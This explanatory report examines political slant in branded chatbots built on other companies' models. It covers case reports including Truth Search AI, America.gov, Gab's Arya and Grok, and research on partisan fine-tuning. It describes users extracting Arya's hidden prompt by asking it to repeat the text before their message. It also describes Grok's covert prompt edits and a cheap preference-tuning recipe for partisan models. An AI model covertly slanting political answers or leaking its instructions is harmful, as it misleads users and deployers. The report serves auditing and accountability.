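# Auditing political influence in chatbots built on other companies' AI models

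## Who builds a branded chatbot, and what each company can change

A branded chatbot is a conversational program that a company offers under its own name, usually on its website or in its app. Newspapers, banks, shops and political groups run them. The answers usually come from a language model that the organisation has rented or downloaded and then adapted, because few companies have the data, hardware and staff to train their own. Each adaptation can change the answer a user gets on immigration or a local ballot measure, and the user normally sees only the logo of the company offering the chatbot.

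The *developer* is the company that trained the base model, the general-purpose language model the product is built on. The *deployer* offers the chatbot to the public under its own name. Between them there is often an *integrator*, which adapts, hosts or resells the model. One company can hold several roles (OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT). The legal term "provider" does not correspond exactly to any of these roles.

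In an invented but ordinary case, a regional newspaper puts a chatbot under its own name on its homepage. It bought the chatbot from a vendor, the integrator in this example. The vendor downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained weights, the numbers that determine its output. The vendor then fine-tuned the model, changing those weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. The newspaper's staff write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any reader's question, and choose the sources the chatbot may use.

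Real products come close to this. Taboola, an advertising company, makes an answer engine called DeeperDive that publishers place on their own sites. Gannett, the owner of USA Today, announced in *USA TODAY Deploys Taboola's DeeperDive AI Answer Engine for all Audiences* that the tool was live for an audience of more than 195 million monthly visitors and drew only on the company's own journalism. Gannett, since renamed USA Today Co., also has 220 regional outlets, according to *Locally Sourced Chum* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answer engine drives more effective advertising at Reach and Independent* that by April 2026 dozens of publishers had tried DeeperDive and, by Taboola's count, seven million people a month were typing questions into it.

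### One question, from the reader and back

A reader of the newspaper types: would the rent cap on next month's ballot help tenants?

The interface has already had some influence by then. It can suggest questions, carry over earlier turns of the conversation or attach the reader's location. When USA Today Co. announced a deal with the AI company Perplexity, a DeeperDive widget at the top of the announcement suggested a question about how the partnership would affect local journalism. When CJR's reporter clicked on it, the answer put wider audiences and possible revenue before the risks.

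Next, the software places the system prompt, which is written in ordinary prose, ahead of the question. The newspaper's prompt might tell the model to give both sides of ballot measures and never to recommend a vote. A change to one sentence of the prompt applies to every conversation. The vendor may have put its own instructions above the newspaper's. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes such instructions as a hierarchy in which higher levels can override lower ones, making it hard to tell which change produced a given answer.

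The software then searches an approved collection for passages about rent caps and pastes the best matches into the same text. A source filter determines what that collection can include. NewsGuard AI, a news chatbot, uses only about 12,000 outlets that the company's journalists have rated as generally reliable, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. Publishers that use DeeperDive can add an outside feed. Tobitt's example is police press releases, which is a somewhat political choice. If the newspaper in the example has run eleven editorials against the rent cap and one interview with a tenant, the software selects from those twelve items.

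The model now receives a single text containing the instructions, passages, conversation and question, and generates an answer. Its weights reflect both the developer's original training and the vendor's fine-tuning, and nothing in them marks which effects came from which company. The answer then passes through any filters the vendor has installed. The interface adds links, labels and perhaps advertisements, and the reader sees the answer under the newspaper's name.

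In the newspaper's case, control and sight of the five layers fall out roughly like this:

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The newspaper, within the vendor's template | Everyone sees the screen; only the two companies see the settings behind it |
| System prompt | The newspaper; the vendor can add text of its own | The newspaper sees its own part, the vendor probably all of it, readers none |
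| Sources | The newspaper picks them; the vendor's software ranks them | Readers see the cited links but not the passages that the search passed over |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor | The vendor; the newspaper knows what the vendor chooses or has agreed to disclose |
| Base model | The developer | Anyone can download the weights; the training data often stay with the developer |

### Other routes from developer to deployer

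The table would look different if the deployer used the model through an API. The weights would stay on servers the deployer does not control, and its software would send text over a paid connection and get answers back. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Klarna's assistant, which is built on OpenAI's models. With API access, the deployer writes the prompt, chooses the sources, and can sometimes buy fine-tuning as a service, but it cannot inspect or edit the weights directly. The developer can also change the model while the deployer's product is running on it.

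Developers have much less control over a model once they release its weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it, retrain it and pass it on. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, lists adapters, hosting services, application builders and app stores as parties that can then become involved. Its examples of adapted models include Vicuna and the medical model Meditron, both fine-tuned from Meta's Llama. The guidance suggests that developers attach licences forbidding harmful uses, but acknowledges that these are hard to enforce once copies circulate beyond the developer's control.

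A cloud company or a gateway (a service that gives customers one connection to many developers' models) can resell a developer's model to the deployer. The deployer then deals with the reseller, and the developer may never learn of the final product. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, record that ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one.

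In a white-label arrangement, one company makes the whole chatbot and another puts its brand on it. Examples include DeeperDive and the search bar that five major publishers were rolling out in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Tap 'Q&A Economy,' Deploy Ad-Supported Answer Engines* (2026). Truth Search AI, the search chatbot that Donald Trump's social network Truth Social offers on Perplexity's technology, roughly fits this description too. A chatbot can also combine several routes. The newspaper's white-label product, for example, is built on a downloaded open-weight model, which the newspaper might not know.

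Public records might not help it find out. Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model companies, ran automated searches over more than 13,000 public documents and identified a network of about 9,700 organisations. Theirs is the widest map of its kind, but public documents leave out private deals, and its coverage is most detailed around the big developers. It is very unlikely to include a contract between a small vendor and a regional newspaper. Records of which models were built from which others also have gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes attempts to trace these lineages as reliant on manual curation and incomplete documentation.

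### Why nobody can judge the parts one at a time

Even with the full list of suppliers, the newspaper might not be able to rule out political slant in the chatbot by testing the base model, fine-tuning, prompt and sources separately. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI components mix more like a blended soup than like Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined.

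They make the comparison precise by drawing the chain as a graph, in which each component *v* is the result of an operation *h* applied to the components directly upstream of it. The chain is non-modular when two different sets of operations, at *v* and upstream of it, would give *v* exactly the same behaviour. Someone who has only the finished chatbot then cannot work out which operations produced it. If the newspaper's chatbot keeps stressing the costs of the rent cap, the cause could be the base model's training, the vendor's examples, a sentence in the prompt or the eleven editorials, and the chatbot's answers alone may not show which.

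Upstream choices also have effects that a downstream company can only partly remove. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They trained the base models under a fairness constraint of varying strength, which penalised them for letting the picture's background affect the result, and then fine-tuned each one under a separate set of constraints. Fine-tuning could undo the upstream constraint, but the stronger that constraint had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned models could reach. Because classifying bird pictures is very different from answering political questions, the result is best read as showing what is possible. It still gives reason to doubt that a neutral base model guarantees a neutral product, or that a vendor's retraining removes all upstream influence.

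Combinations can also go wrong when every component works roughly as its maker intended. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model writes a crisis response, turning a passing complaint into a formal report. Hiring software offers a less hypothetical example. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, point out that a résumé parser that shows no bias on its own can still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score.

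A firm usually knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, so it is badly placed to notice interactions between components further up the supply chain, which Hopkins and colleagues call "hidden interactions". The newspaper's chatbot could easily have one. If the developer scraped the newspaper's archive years ago for training data, the same editorials now shape the chatbot's answer through both the model's weights and the search, and nobody at the newspaper or the vendor has any reason to look for this.

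Asking suppliers to explain their parts of the system is of limited help. Hopkins and colleagues studied a company that must explain its system's output by combining its own explanation with those its suppliers pass down. They proved that the error in the combined explanation can grow exponentially with the length of the supply chain. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations drifted further from the true ones as chains got longer and wider. The theorem covers numerical explanations of how small changes in an input change a prediction. Nobody explains a chatbot's politics that way, so the exact rate does not carry over, but the cause of the error does, because each firm still relies on summaries of things it cannot inspect.

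Sharma and Molamohammadi found a similar split in hiring. Employers are legally responsible for tools whose algorithms they cannot inspect, while vendors control the algorithms but see little of how customers use the tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi also argue that no single party could audit the whole system even if all of them cooperated. That seems too strong, at least for a chain as short as the newspaper's. An auditor with the vendor's training examples, the newspaper's prompt and a copy of the running system would know a great deal. The difficulty is getting one auditor access to all three. Neumann and Singh note that open weights do not remove this difficulty, because the software around an open model can stay closed.

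Common auditing practice fits this situation poorly. According to Neumann and Singh, auditors usually either examine a model apart from any product or test a finished application from outside. Auditors who examine only the model never see the newspaper's prompt, while those who test the application may well catch the skewed answers about rent caps but usually cannot tell which layer produced them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), some risks arise only from the interaction between suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the product is in use, and even then the company that is supposed to manage them may not know they exist.

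Newsrooms that build their own chatbots have fewer companies between the model and the reader, but they still can't fully predict the answers. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet launched a chatbot for the 2024 European Parliament elections, and it answered about 160,000 questions. Journalists checked possible answers during development and made random checks afterwards. CJR quotes Martin Schori, the newspaper's deputy managing editor, as saying, "With the bot, we didn't know exactly what it was going to answer."

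### Slanted answers and changed minds

Two different worries tend to travel together under the name of political influence. One concerns the text. *Slant* is a measured tendency of a chatbot's answers to favour one side of a contested question. An auditor puts a fixed set of questions to the chatbot, rates each answer by which side it favours and by how much, and averages the ratings. (What counts as a zero on that scale is a judgement, and people will dispute it.) The other worry concerns readers. The *opinion effect* is the change in users' views that the chatbot causes, and measuring it takes people:

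opinion effect = average view of those who used the chatbot − average view of a comparison group

The two groups have to be alike beforehand, which in practice means that researchers assign people to them at random.

Neither a chatbot's slant nor its effect on opinion can be calculated from the other. A chatbot may lean heavily against the rent cap without changing anyone's opinion, because its users distrust it, have already decided, or only ask about football. It may also change opinions without leaning, since a user who learns from an accurate answer that the cap exempts new buildings might reasonably switch sides.

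Balanced answers can also mislead. When CJR's reporter asked DeeperDive whether Tylenol causes autism, it first called the link "a controversial topic with varying perspectives" and only later mentioned that scientists had responded to the Trump administration's claim with significant scepticism. An auditor scoring for even-handedness might pass that opening, but scoring the text would not show how it affects a worried parent's beliefs.

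Raman and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on fairness. They distinguish among a model's outputs, the decisions people make with those outputs, and the cumulative result across a society, and they treat measurements of output as only a preliminary look. An audit for slant is also preliminary. It can establish that a product's answers lean to one side, which may be enough to breach a promise of neutrality, but showing that the product shifted votes on the rent cap requires evidence from voters.

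Suppose a tenants' group complains that the newspaper's chatbot is campaigning against the cap. The newspaper has its prompt and source list but has never seen the fine-tuning data. The vendor has that data but hasn't read the editorials. The developer published the model's weights a year ago and doesn't know the newspaper exists. The tenants' group can only type questions into the chatbot and has some screenshots. It is unclear which of them can check the product, which of them has to, and what evidence would settle the complaint.

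## Case reports of chatbots whose politics were set downstream

The tenants' group with its screenshots is in much the same position as the reporters who uncovered most of the known cases. The reporters typed questions into another company's product, saved the answers and asked the companies involved to explain them. This kind of work can sometimes establish that somebody used a particular layer for a political end. Reporters choose products with famous owners, so their cases don't show how common such chatbots are. Nobody in the cases below measured users' opinions before and after they used the chatbot, so any effect on those opinions is unknown.

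### Truth Search AI

On August 6, 2025, Trump Media & Technology Group, the owner of Truth Social, opened a public test of Truth Search AI. Donald Trump is the company's largest shareholder. The chatbot runs on Perplexity's Sonar API, which searches the web and returns a written answer with links. In its announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* (2025), Trump Media promised to "exponentially increase the amount of information" available to its users.

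In *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources*, Axios asked Truth Search AI and Perplexity's free public website the same seven questions at roughly the same time. Six were about politics, including whether Trump lost the 2020 election and why Congress impeached him, and one was about whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good. The answers were mostly similar, but the two services had no sources in common. On Truth Social, Fox News was the most common or only source for all seven questions, and the remaining links went to Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public site's sources included Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico.

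This is the best-designed of the early tests because asking both products at the same time rules out a change in the news. The public site isn't a perfect control, since it may use a different model or different instructions, and one answer per question doesn't show how much the links vary between tries. But chance is unlikely to explain the complete lack of overlap across seven questions.

Who narrowed the sources has to be inferred from incomplete statements. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social was an ordinary API customer and that Truth Social alone would have set any limit on sources. It also said that Truth Social had full control of the configuration, according to Storyboard18's *Donald Trump's Truth Social challenges Google with Perplexity AI partnership* (2025). Harwell's Washington Post article *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (2025) reports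 that Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer first said Truth Social had used a "source selection" feature, though Perplexity didn't know for which websites. Dwyer later said that it probably had, but that Perplexity couldn't be sure because it does not see what customers do with the API. Trump Media never answered Axios, and its spokeswoman replied to Harwell by insulting the Post's reporters.

Nobody with access to the settings has therefore confirmed what they are. There is still a strong case for inferring that Trump Media chose the sources. Perplexity offers a source filter, which Axios noted the company had called a top request from users. Developer documentation from TanStack, which makes open-source programming tools, says customers can give Perplexity's search tool a list of up to 20 sites either to use exclusively or to leave out. Allowing only five or six conservative outlets would produce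 what Axios saw. Storyboard18 also reports that Perplexity rejected suggestions of bias by saying the AI relies on a wide range of sources, which is odd because the company says it can't see the configuration.

Despite these narrow sources, the chatbot often gave answers unlikely to please its owner. For *Truth Social's new AI search engine basically just pushes Fox News*, in The Verge, Weatherbed asked it whether Trump's tariffs were improving the economy. It answered that they had not done so overall and were associated with a net negative effect, and all five links went to Fox Business. Harwell got answers that tariffs are a tax on Americans, that the 2020 election wasn't stolen and that, contrary to what Trump had just posted, crime in Washington was not out of control. Asked to name the best president, the chatbot cited Fox News for polls in which Barack Obama was the most favourably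 viewed living president.

The pattern held for months. In November 2025 the political site The Bulwark asked Truth Social's chatbot five questions. The chatbot said that Trump had lied about the election being stolen, that he had ended no wars since returning to office, and that grocery prices had not fallen. The New Republic's *Trump's Truth Social AI Chatbot Is Hilariously Backfiring* reprinted the questions and answers.

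Restricting a chatbot to a narrow set of sources doesn't necessarily determine its conclusions. The filter doesn't control what the permitted pages report, and a Fox Business article about tariffs may well include price figures that count against them. The filter also doesn't change the model's weights, which were already trained on a great deal of writing about the 2020 election from other sources. David Karpf, a political communication scholar whom Harwell interviewed, made the related point that an owner can deny what was accepted as true yesterday, but can't change the archived record of what people said in earlier years.

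These reports should be read cautiously. Most of the questions that reporters chose have a documented answer, which leaves little room for the chatbot's sources to affect its response. Asking whether tariffs are worth their cost would be a harder test than asking whether they raise prices. Contradictions may also be overreported, because "president's chatbot contradicts president" is a much better headline than the reverse. Not every answer went against Trump. Weatherbed mentions that the news site 404 Media found the chatbot quick to dismiss any criminal link between Trump and Jeffrey Epstein's sex trafficking.

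Android Authority's *I pit Truth Social's Perplexity-powered Truth AI against Perplexity Pro* (2025) compared Truth Search AI with Perplexity's paid version, using a new Truth Social account so that earlier activity couldn't affect the results. On the previous administration's economic record, the paid version used as many as 20 sources, while Truth Search AI used a handful, mostly Fox News, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. The reviewer saw no significant bias in the answers. But on a question about how the public felt about the current administration, Truth Search AI got the approval ratings badly wrong, though it gave much the same overall picture as the paid version. The narrow range of sources may have made that answer less accurate without biasing its conclusion, but one answer isn't enough to rule out an ordinary mistake.

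Very little followed from any of this. When a reporter tried the tool for CJR's *Going Nuclear* (2026), it kept crashing, and it answered a question about the latest news on the Iran war with a list of ten sources, all of them Fox News. The tool was still in use in October 2026, when, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's Very Own Truth Social AI Evaluates His Interview Transcripts* (2026), a YouTuber included it among seven AI models asked to estimate Trump's IQ from interview transcripts. CJR reports that the website had 22.5 million visits in March 2026, but it is unknown how many visitors used the search tool or what they believed afterwards.

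### America.gov

The US government's chatbot, which has a far broader set of sources, also contradicted the president. America.gov went live on September 29, 2026. Its chatbot uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, as Stan (2026) reports in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, runs it. The chatbot's answers draw on about 29,000 government websites.

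Associated Press reporters tried the chatbot on launch day. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot told them that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the 2020 result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the chatbot began declining "political questions", which now included whether he had ever been impeached or convicted of a felony.

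The findings in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) support less than its headline, which credits the White House with making the chatbot stop. At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked who had won in 2020 and the chatbot refused to answer. It told a colleague in northwest Arkansas that Biden had won, and another colleague, in Florida, found that the wording of the question could affect the answer. By the time the article came out that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers much like those from just after the launch.

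Somebody could have added a sentence to the system prompt and later removed it. Lotz's experts had other explanations. David Nesting, a former technology official at the government's personnel agency, suggested that a question about the election might be so close to the limit of what the model treats as too political that chance determines the response. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, or the site might be serving stored answers, which it can keep for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but thought the guardrails could also be steering the output towards what the president or the party wants. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond to questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot declined to share its instructions.

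By October 1 the chatbot was avoiding some political questions but still debunking other claims of Trump's, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The public knew the base models, the builder, the operator and the pool of sources, much more than readers of a regional newspaper would know, but still couldn't tell which layer had changed or whether anyone had changed it.

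An auditor who counts refusals as neutral would have rated the refusing version more even-handed than the launch version, although the only change was that the chatbot had stopped confirming who won an election.

### Conclusions written into the prompt

Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, wrote political views directly into the system prompt of its chatbot, Arya. In 2024 users got Arya to print the prompt by asking it to repeat the text that came before their message. The prompt described Arya as unbiased but also listed views for it to express, including that climate change is a scam, that the 2020 election was rigged and that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated.

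The contrast with Truth Search AI is instructive. Trump Media appears to have restricted what the model could read and left the conclusions open, whereas Gab wrote the conclusions down. That needs no training and no special data, only a few lines of English. The evidence is better too, because a leaked prompt identifies the layer and very probably the author. (Models do sometimes invent a prompt when asked for one, so a leak is worth more when several people extract the same text.)

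xAI's Grok has produced the clearest record of instructions changing and behaviour changing with them. xAI trains Grok and also runs it on X, the social network it owns, so developer and deployer are one company. On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering posts on unrelated subjects, baseball among them, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply account on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company reversed the change, promised closer review of future edits and began publishing Grok's prompts. It did not name the person responsible.

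Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Harwell, Elon Musk had been pushing xAI to make it more "politically incorrect". xAI blamed an update that instructed the chatbot, among other things, not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and said this had made it prone to repeating extremist views from users' posts. The company said the fault lay in the code around the model, not in the model itself, and removed the instructions.

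In both incidents the behaviour appeared soon after an edit and stopped once xAI reversed it, which is about as close to an experiment as a case report can come. However, the explanation of the cause comes from xAI, and outsiders had no logs to check it against. The July episode also shows that an instruction can have effects that its wording does not suggest. Arya's prompt spelled out the opinions Gab wanted, whereas none of the lines xAI quoted mentioned Hitler, and whoever wrote them presumably did not expect what followed.

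Grok's political changes have not been limited to short-lived edits. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had moved noticeably in response to Washington's politics. The quizzes can't distinguish a change in Grok's prompt from a change in its training.

Other organisations can inherit these shifts without changing anything themselves. In February 2026 a US government nutrition website was sending visitors to Grok, and a statement given to Government Executive (2026) described this as the publicly available version. Neither the White House nor the two departments involved would answer specific questions about guardrails. If the website adds nothing of its own, whatever instructions xAI gives the public Grok also apply to the website's visitors when they use it.

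### A Chinese model retrained in California

Perplexity couldn't see what Truth Social had done with its API, but six months earlier it had announced a political change of its own to another company's model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. R1 refused questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, or answered them with the Chinese government's position. In February, Perplexity published a fine-tuned version called R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

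According to Perplexity, experts identified about 300 topics that are censored in China. The company then gathered about 40,000 prompts on those topics from its users, with their permission, and trained the model on the prompts paired with factual answers. It tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples and reported that the model now dealt fully with the sensitive topics, while its scores in mathematics and reasoning had barely changed.

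In this case, the company made the change through fine-tuning and disclosed it itself. A downstream company decided which answers to political questions count as factual and trained that decision into the weights, where no deployer can remove it by editing a prompt. Most readers outside China will think the change was for the better, but the method doesn't depend on the list of topics being a good one. A vendor with 300 topics of its own and the money for 40,000 examples could use it to shift answers in another direction, and wouldn't have to publish a description.

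### The supplier that said no

Dean.Bot was built to be openly partisan. We Deserve Better, a political fundraising group, was backing Congressman Dean Phillips against Joe Biden for the 2024 Democratic nomination. It had a start-up called Delphi use an OpenAI model to build a chatbot that talked to voters in Phillips's persona, with a notice that they were talking to an AI. After the Washington Post wrote about the group that January, days before the New Hampshire primary, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account for breaking its usage policies, which barred political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. Delphi took the bot down.

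OpenAI could cut off Dean.Bot because all of the bot's answers came from OpenAI's servers. Matt Krisiloff, one of the group's founders, had asked Delphi to switch to open-source models, which would have put the bot out of OpenAI's reach. Suppliers with this kind of control may not want to use it. Perplexity was in a similar position with Truth Social, but Dwyer told Harwell that the sources were "their choice for their audience".

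Dean.Bot's political side was clear without an audit. Cases in which the deployer doesn't disclose a chatbot's political slant are harder, and they are almost certainly under-represented here. People examined the chatbots from Gab and Trump Media because those companies' politics are well known. A vendor that had quietly trained a newspaper's chatbot to play down the case for rent caps would not attract the same attention.

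### Products that do not name their base model

Outsiders sometimes learn the identity of a product's base model by accident. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, launched the model Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user inspecting the assistant's requests found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had used Kimi, said that most of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into Cursor's own further training, and conceded that it should have mentioned Kimi at the outset. Moonshot said the use was authorised.

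Composer 2 writes software, and the complaints were about credit and candour, not politics. The case is still relevant to political chatbots because the discovery would have been easy to prevent. The identifier was a leftover label that Cursor could have renamed before the launch. Cursor's customers are also programmers, some of whom look at such identifiers for fun, while most people who ask a newspaper's chatbot about the rent cap do not.

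## How prompts, fine-tuning and source selection change political output

Reporters who tested Truth Search AI and America.gov had to guess which layer caused the output they saw. Researchers with their own copy of a model can test this more directly by changing one layer, leaving the others alone and asking the same questions before and after. Most of the experiments below used models that are now at least a generation old, and many used small, downloadable models of the kind a vendor selling to regional newspapers might well use.

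### Training a model to take a side

Shangbin Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that small language models adopt the political leanings of partisan text included in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict words. Pretraining a large model costs far too much for most vendors, but *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) describes a cheaper method that works on a model that has already been trained.

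The researchers started with Truth Social posts for a right-leaning version and posts from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums for a left-leaning one. They used Llama 3 70B to discard posts that were irrelevant or didn't fit the target ideology, and to write an instruction to match each remaining post. The same model then wrote two replies to each instruction, one consistent with the target ideology and one opposed to it. One instruction was about how to make sure that sources on geopolitical history are credible. In the right-leaning set, the preferred reply recommends the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute, Fox News and Breitbart. The rejected reply recommends cross-checking several outlets and names the New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC.

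These pairs are the raw material for preference tuning. A language model gives every possible reply a probability, and preference tuning adjusts the weights so that the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. Agiza and colleagues used a version called direct preference optimisation, which tries to widen this margin for each pair:

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred reply) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected reply)

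The old probabilities come from the model before tuning. The formula counts only changes from that starting point, and the incentive to widen the margin fades as the margin grows, so the model keeps most of its fluency and general knowledge. The formula contains nothing political, so any political effect comes from somebody's choice of which reply to label as preferred. The same procedure would work on pairs of replies about rent caps.

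Fine-tuning a model to change its political output doesn't take much computing. Agiza and colleagues froze the original weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), Wachter, Radloff and colleagues made liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, and reported spending less than ten dollars on OpenAI's API.

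### Nine partisan models compared

Two of the *PoliTune* researchers returned to these models in April 2026. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) compared the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral with seven models that were only prompted to play a role: the ordinary Llama 3 and Mistral, Qwen 2.5, Phi-4, Gemma 3, Grok 2 and GPT-4.1. A single sentence in the system prompt told each of the seven to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

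Korver and colleagues measured effectiveness, meaning how far each model had moved to the intended political side, in two ways. They gave the model the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and had three other models rate its answers to open questions, such as what it thought of the Republican Party. They also checked whether the model could still do multiple-choice logic problems.

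One-sentence role prompts and fine-tuning both moved the models in the intended direction, and the largest role-playing models moved furthest. But the role-playing versions of Llama and Mistral stayed to the left of the fine-tuned versions, whichever side they were assigned. The unmodified models lean slightly left, and a role prompt seems to leave more of that lean in place than fine-tuning does.

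Fine-tuning did more damage to reasoning. Mistral's score on the logic questions fell from 50.6% to 26.6% after right-wing training, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options. After left-wing training it fell to 45.0%. Llama's score fell from 61.1% to 51.2% after left-wing training and barely changed after right-wing training. This uneven pattern probably reflects the quality of the training data more than either ideology.

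To measure *fairness*, Korver and colleagues had GPT-4 write 40 short profiles of ordinary Americans, then asked the models to complete a sentence about each person, described once as liberal and once as conservative. The scores below compare how positive the completions were, on a scale from −10 to 10. Negative scores mean the completions were more positive about liberals.

| Model | Unmodified | Left, role-playing | Left, fine-tuned | Right, role-playing | Right, fine-tuned |
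|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | +1.50 | +1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | −3.25 | −1.25 | +2.50 | +0.50 |

In all four pairs, the fine-tuned model treated liberals and conservatives more equally than the role-playing one. This was true of the right-wing fine-tuned models even though they scored further right on the questionnaire. A model told to act as a partisan may be producing a caricature of one. Completions about famous politicians mostly showed the same difference in anger and toxicity, although those from the two left-wing Mistral models were about equally angry.

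*Truthfulness* was the share of acceptable answers to 259 questions about common misconceptions, 90 of them on politically sensitive subjects such as religion, stereotypes and conspiracies. Fine-tuning tended to lower truthfulness more than role-playing did, especially in right-wing versions, but left-wing fine-tuning improved the answers to sensitive questions. The paper concludes that models with stronger political alignment are less truthful. However, its alignment scores run from left to right, so the correlations behind that conclusion (between −0.51 and −0.60) show that models further to the right did worse on sensitive questions. They do not show that models did worse as they became more partisan in either direction.

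The last measure, *persuasiveness*, came from 192 Americans who rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after reading a model's argument. Models that wrote angrier and more toxic text tended to produce larger changes in agreement. The study had no comparison group, and the survey included a direct question about whether the argument had changed the reader's mind, so these figures are weak evidence that the arguments changed opinions.

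The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning is based on two small models and one source of training data. It still matters to auditors because a crude prompt leaves signs, such as hostility to opponents, that a careful fine-tune may not. An audit that looks for angry language would therefore be more likely to catch the prompt than the fine-tune.

### Drift that nobody intended

A vendor with no political aim might fine-tune a model on a few dozen business questions to give it a suitable tone for a newspaper's finance pages. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) tested what such training does to answers on other subjects.

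Researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had one model answer each from a free-market, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint, in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's screening for fine-tuning. The researchers then trained a separate copy of another model, GPT-4.1, on each dataset and asked the copies about topics the training data never mentioned, including criminal justice, medicine and the environment. A judge model scored the political lean of every answer from 0 to 1. The shift was the score after training minus the score before, so a positive number meant a move to the left.

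The free-market copy moved by −0.186 on average across these unrelated topics, and the left-leaning copy by +0.168. Training on practical data had nearly the same effect. A set of 62 business and finance questions, on topics such as pricing and portfolio allocation, produced shifts of −0.135 and +0.131, depending on the slant of the answers. Fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who explains problems in structural terms, moved the model by +0.152. Even the copy trained on "balanced" economics ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Answers on everyday subjects such as holiday planning and food choices also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved.

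Standard checks would probably miss this, because all the political models scored within one percentage point of the original on a mathematics test. Mixing in an equal amount of general-purpose training data helped only partly. The left-leaning copy still showed a significant shift in all ten categories, and the free-market copy in two.

Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt to see whether its answers would shift in the same way. On economics, the examples reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, they usually moved the answers in the same direction, but much less. A vendor could use this as a cheap test before paying for training, though finding little change wouldn't rule out a shift after training.

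Their explanation is that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and then answers everything as that person. They build on earlier work on "emergent misalignment", which found that training models on insecure computer code made them behave badly in unrelated conversations. Part of the effect may be word association rather than ideology, since the free-market copies also became more likely to choose right over left at a fork in the road and starboard over port.

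The size of the drift is also uncertain. Repeating the experiment with the open-weight model Gemma 3 gave shifts of only −0.04 and +0.09, and the GPT-4.1 copies moved by a few hundredths of a point on an outside survey-based test. The direction is not always predictable either. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to prefer coastal American teams and another to prefer southern ones. The expectation was that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative, but answers to nine political questions changed without a clear pattern, occasionally by a great deal.

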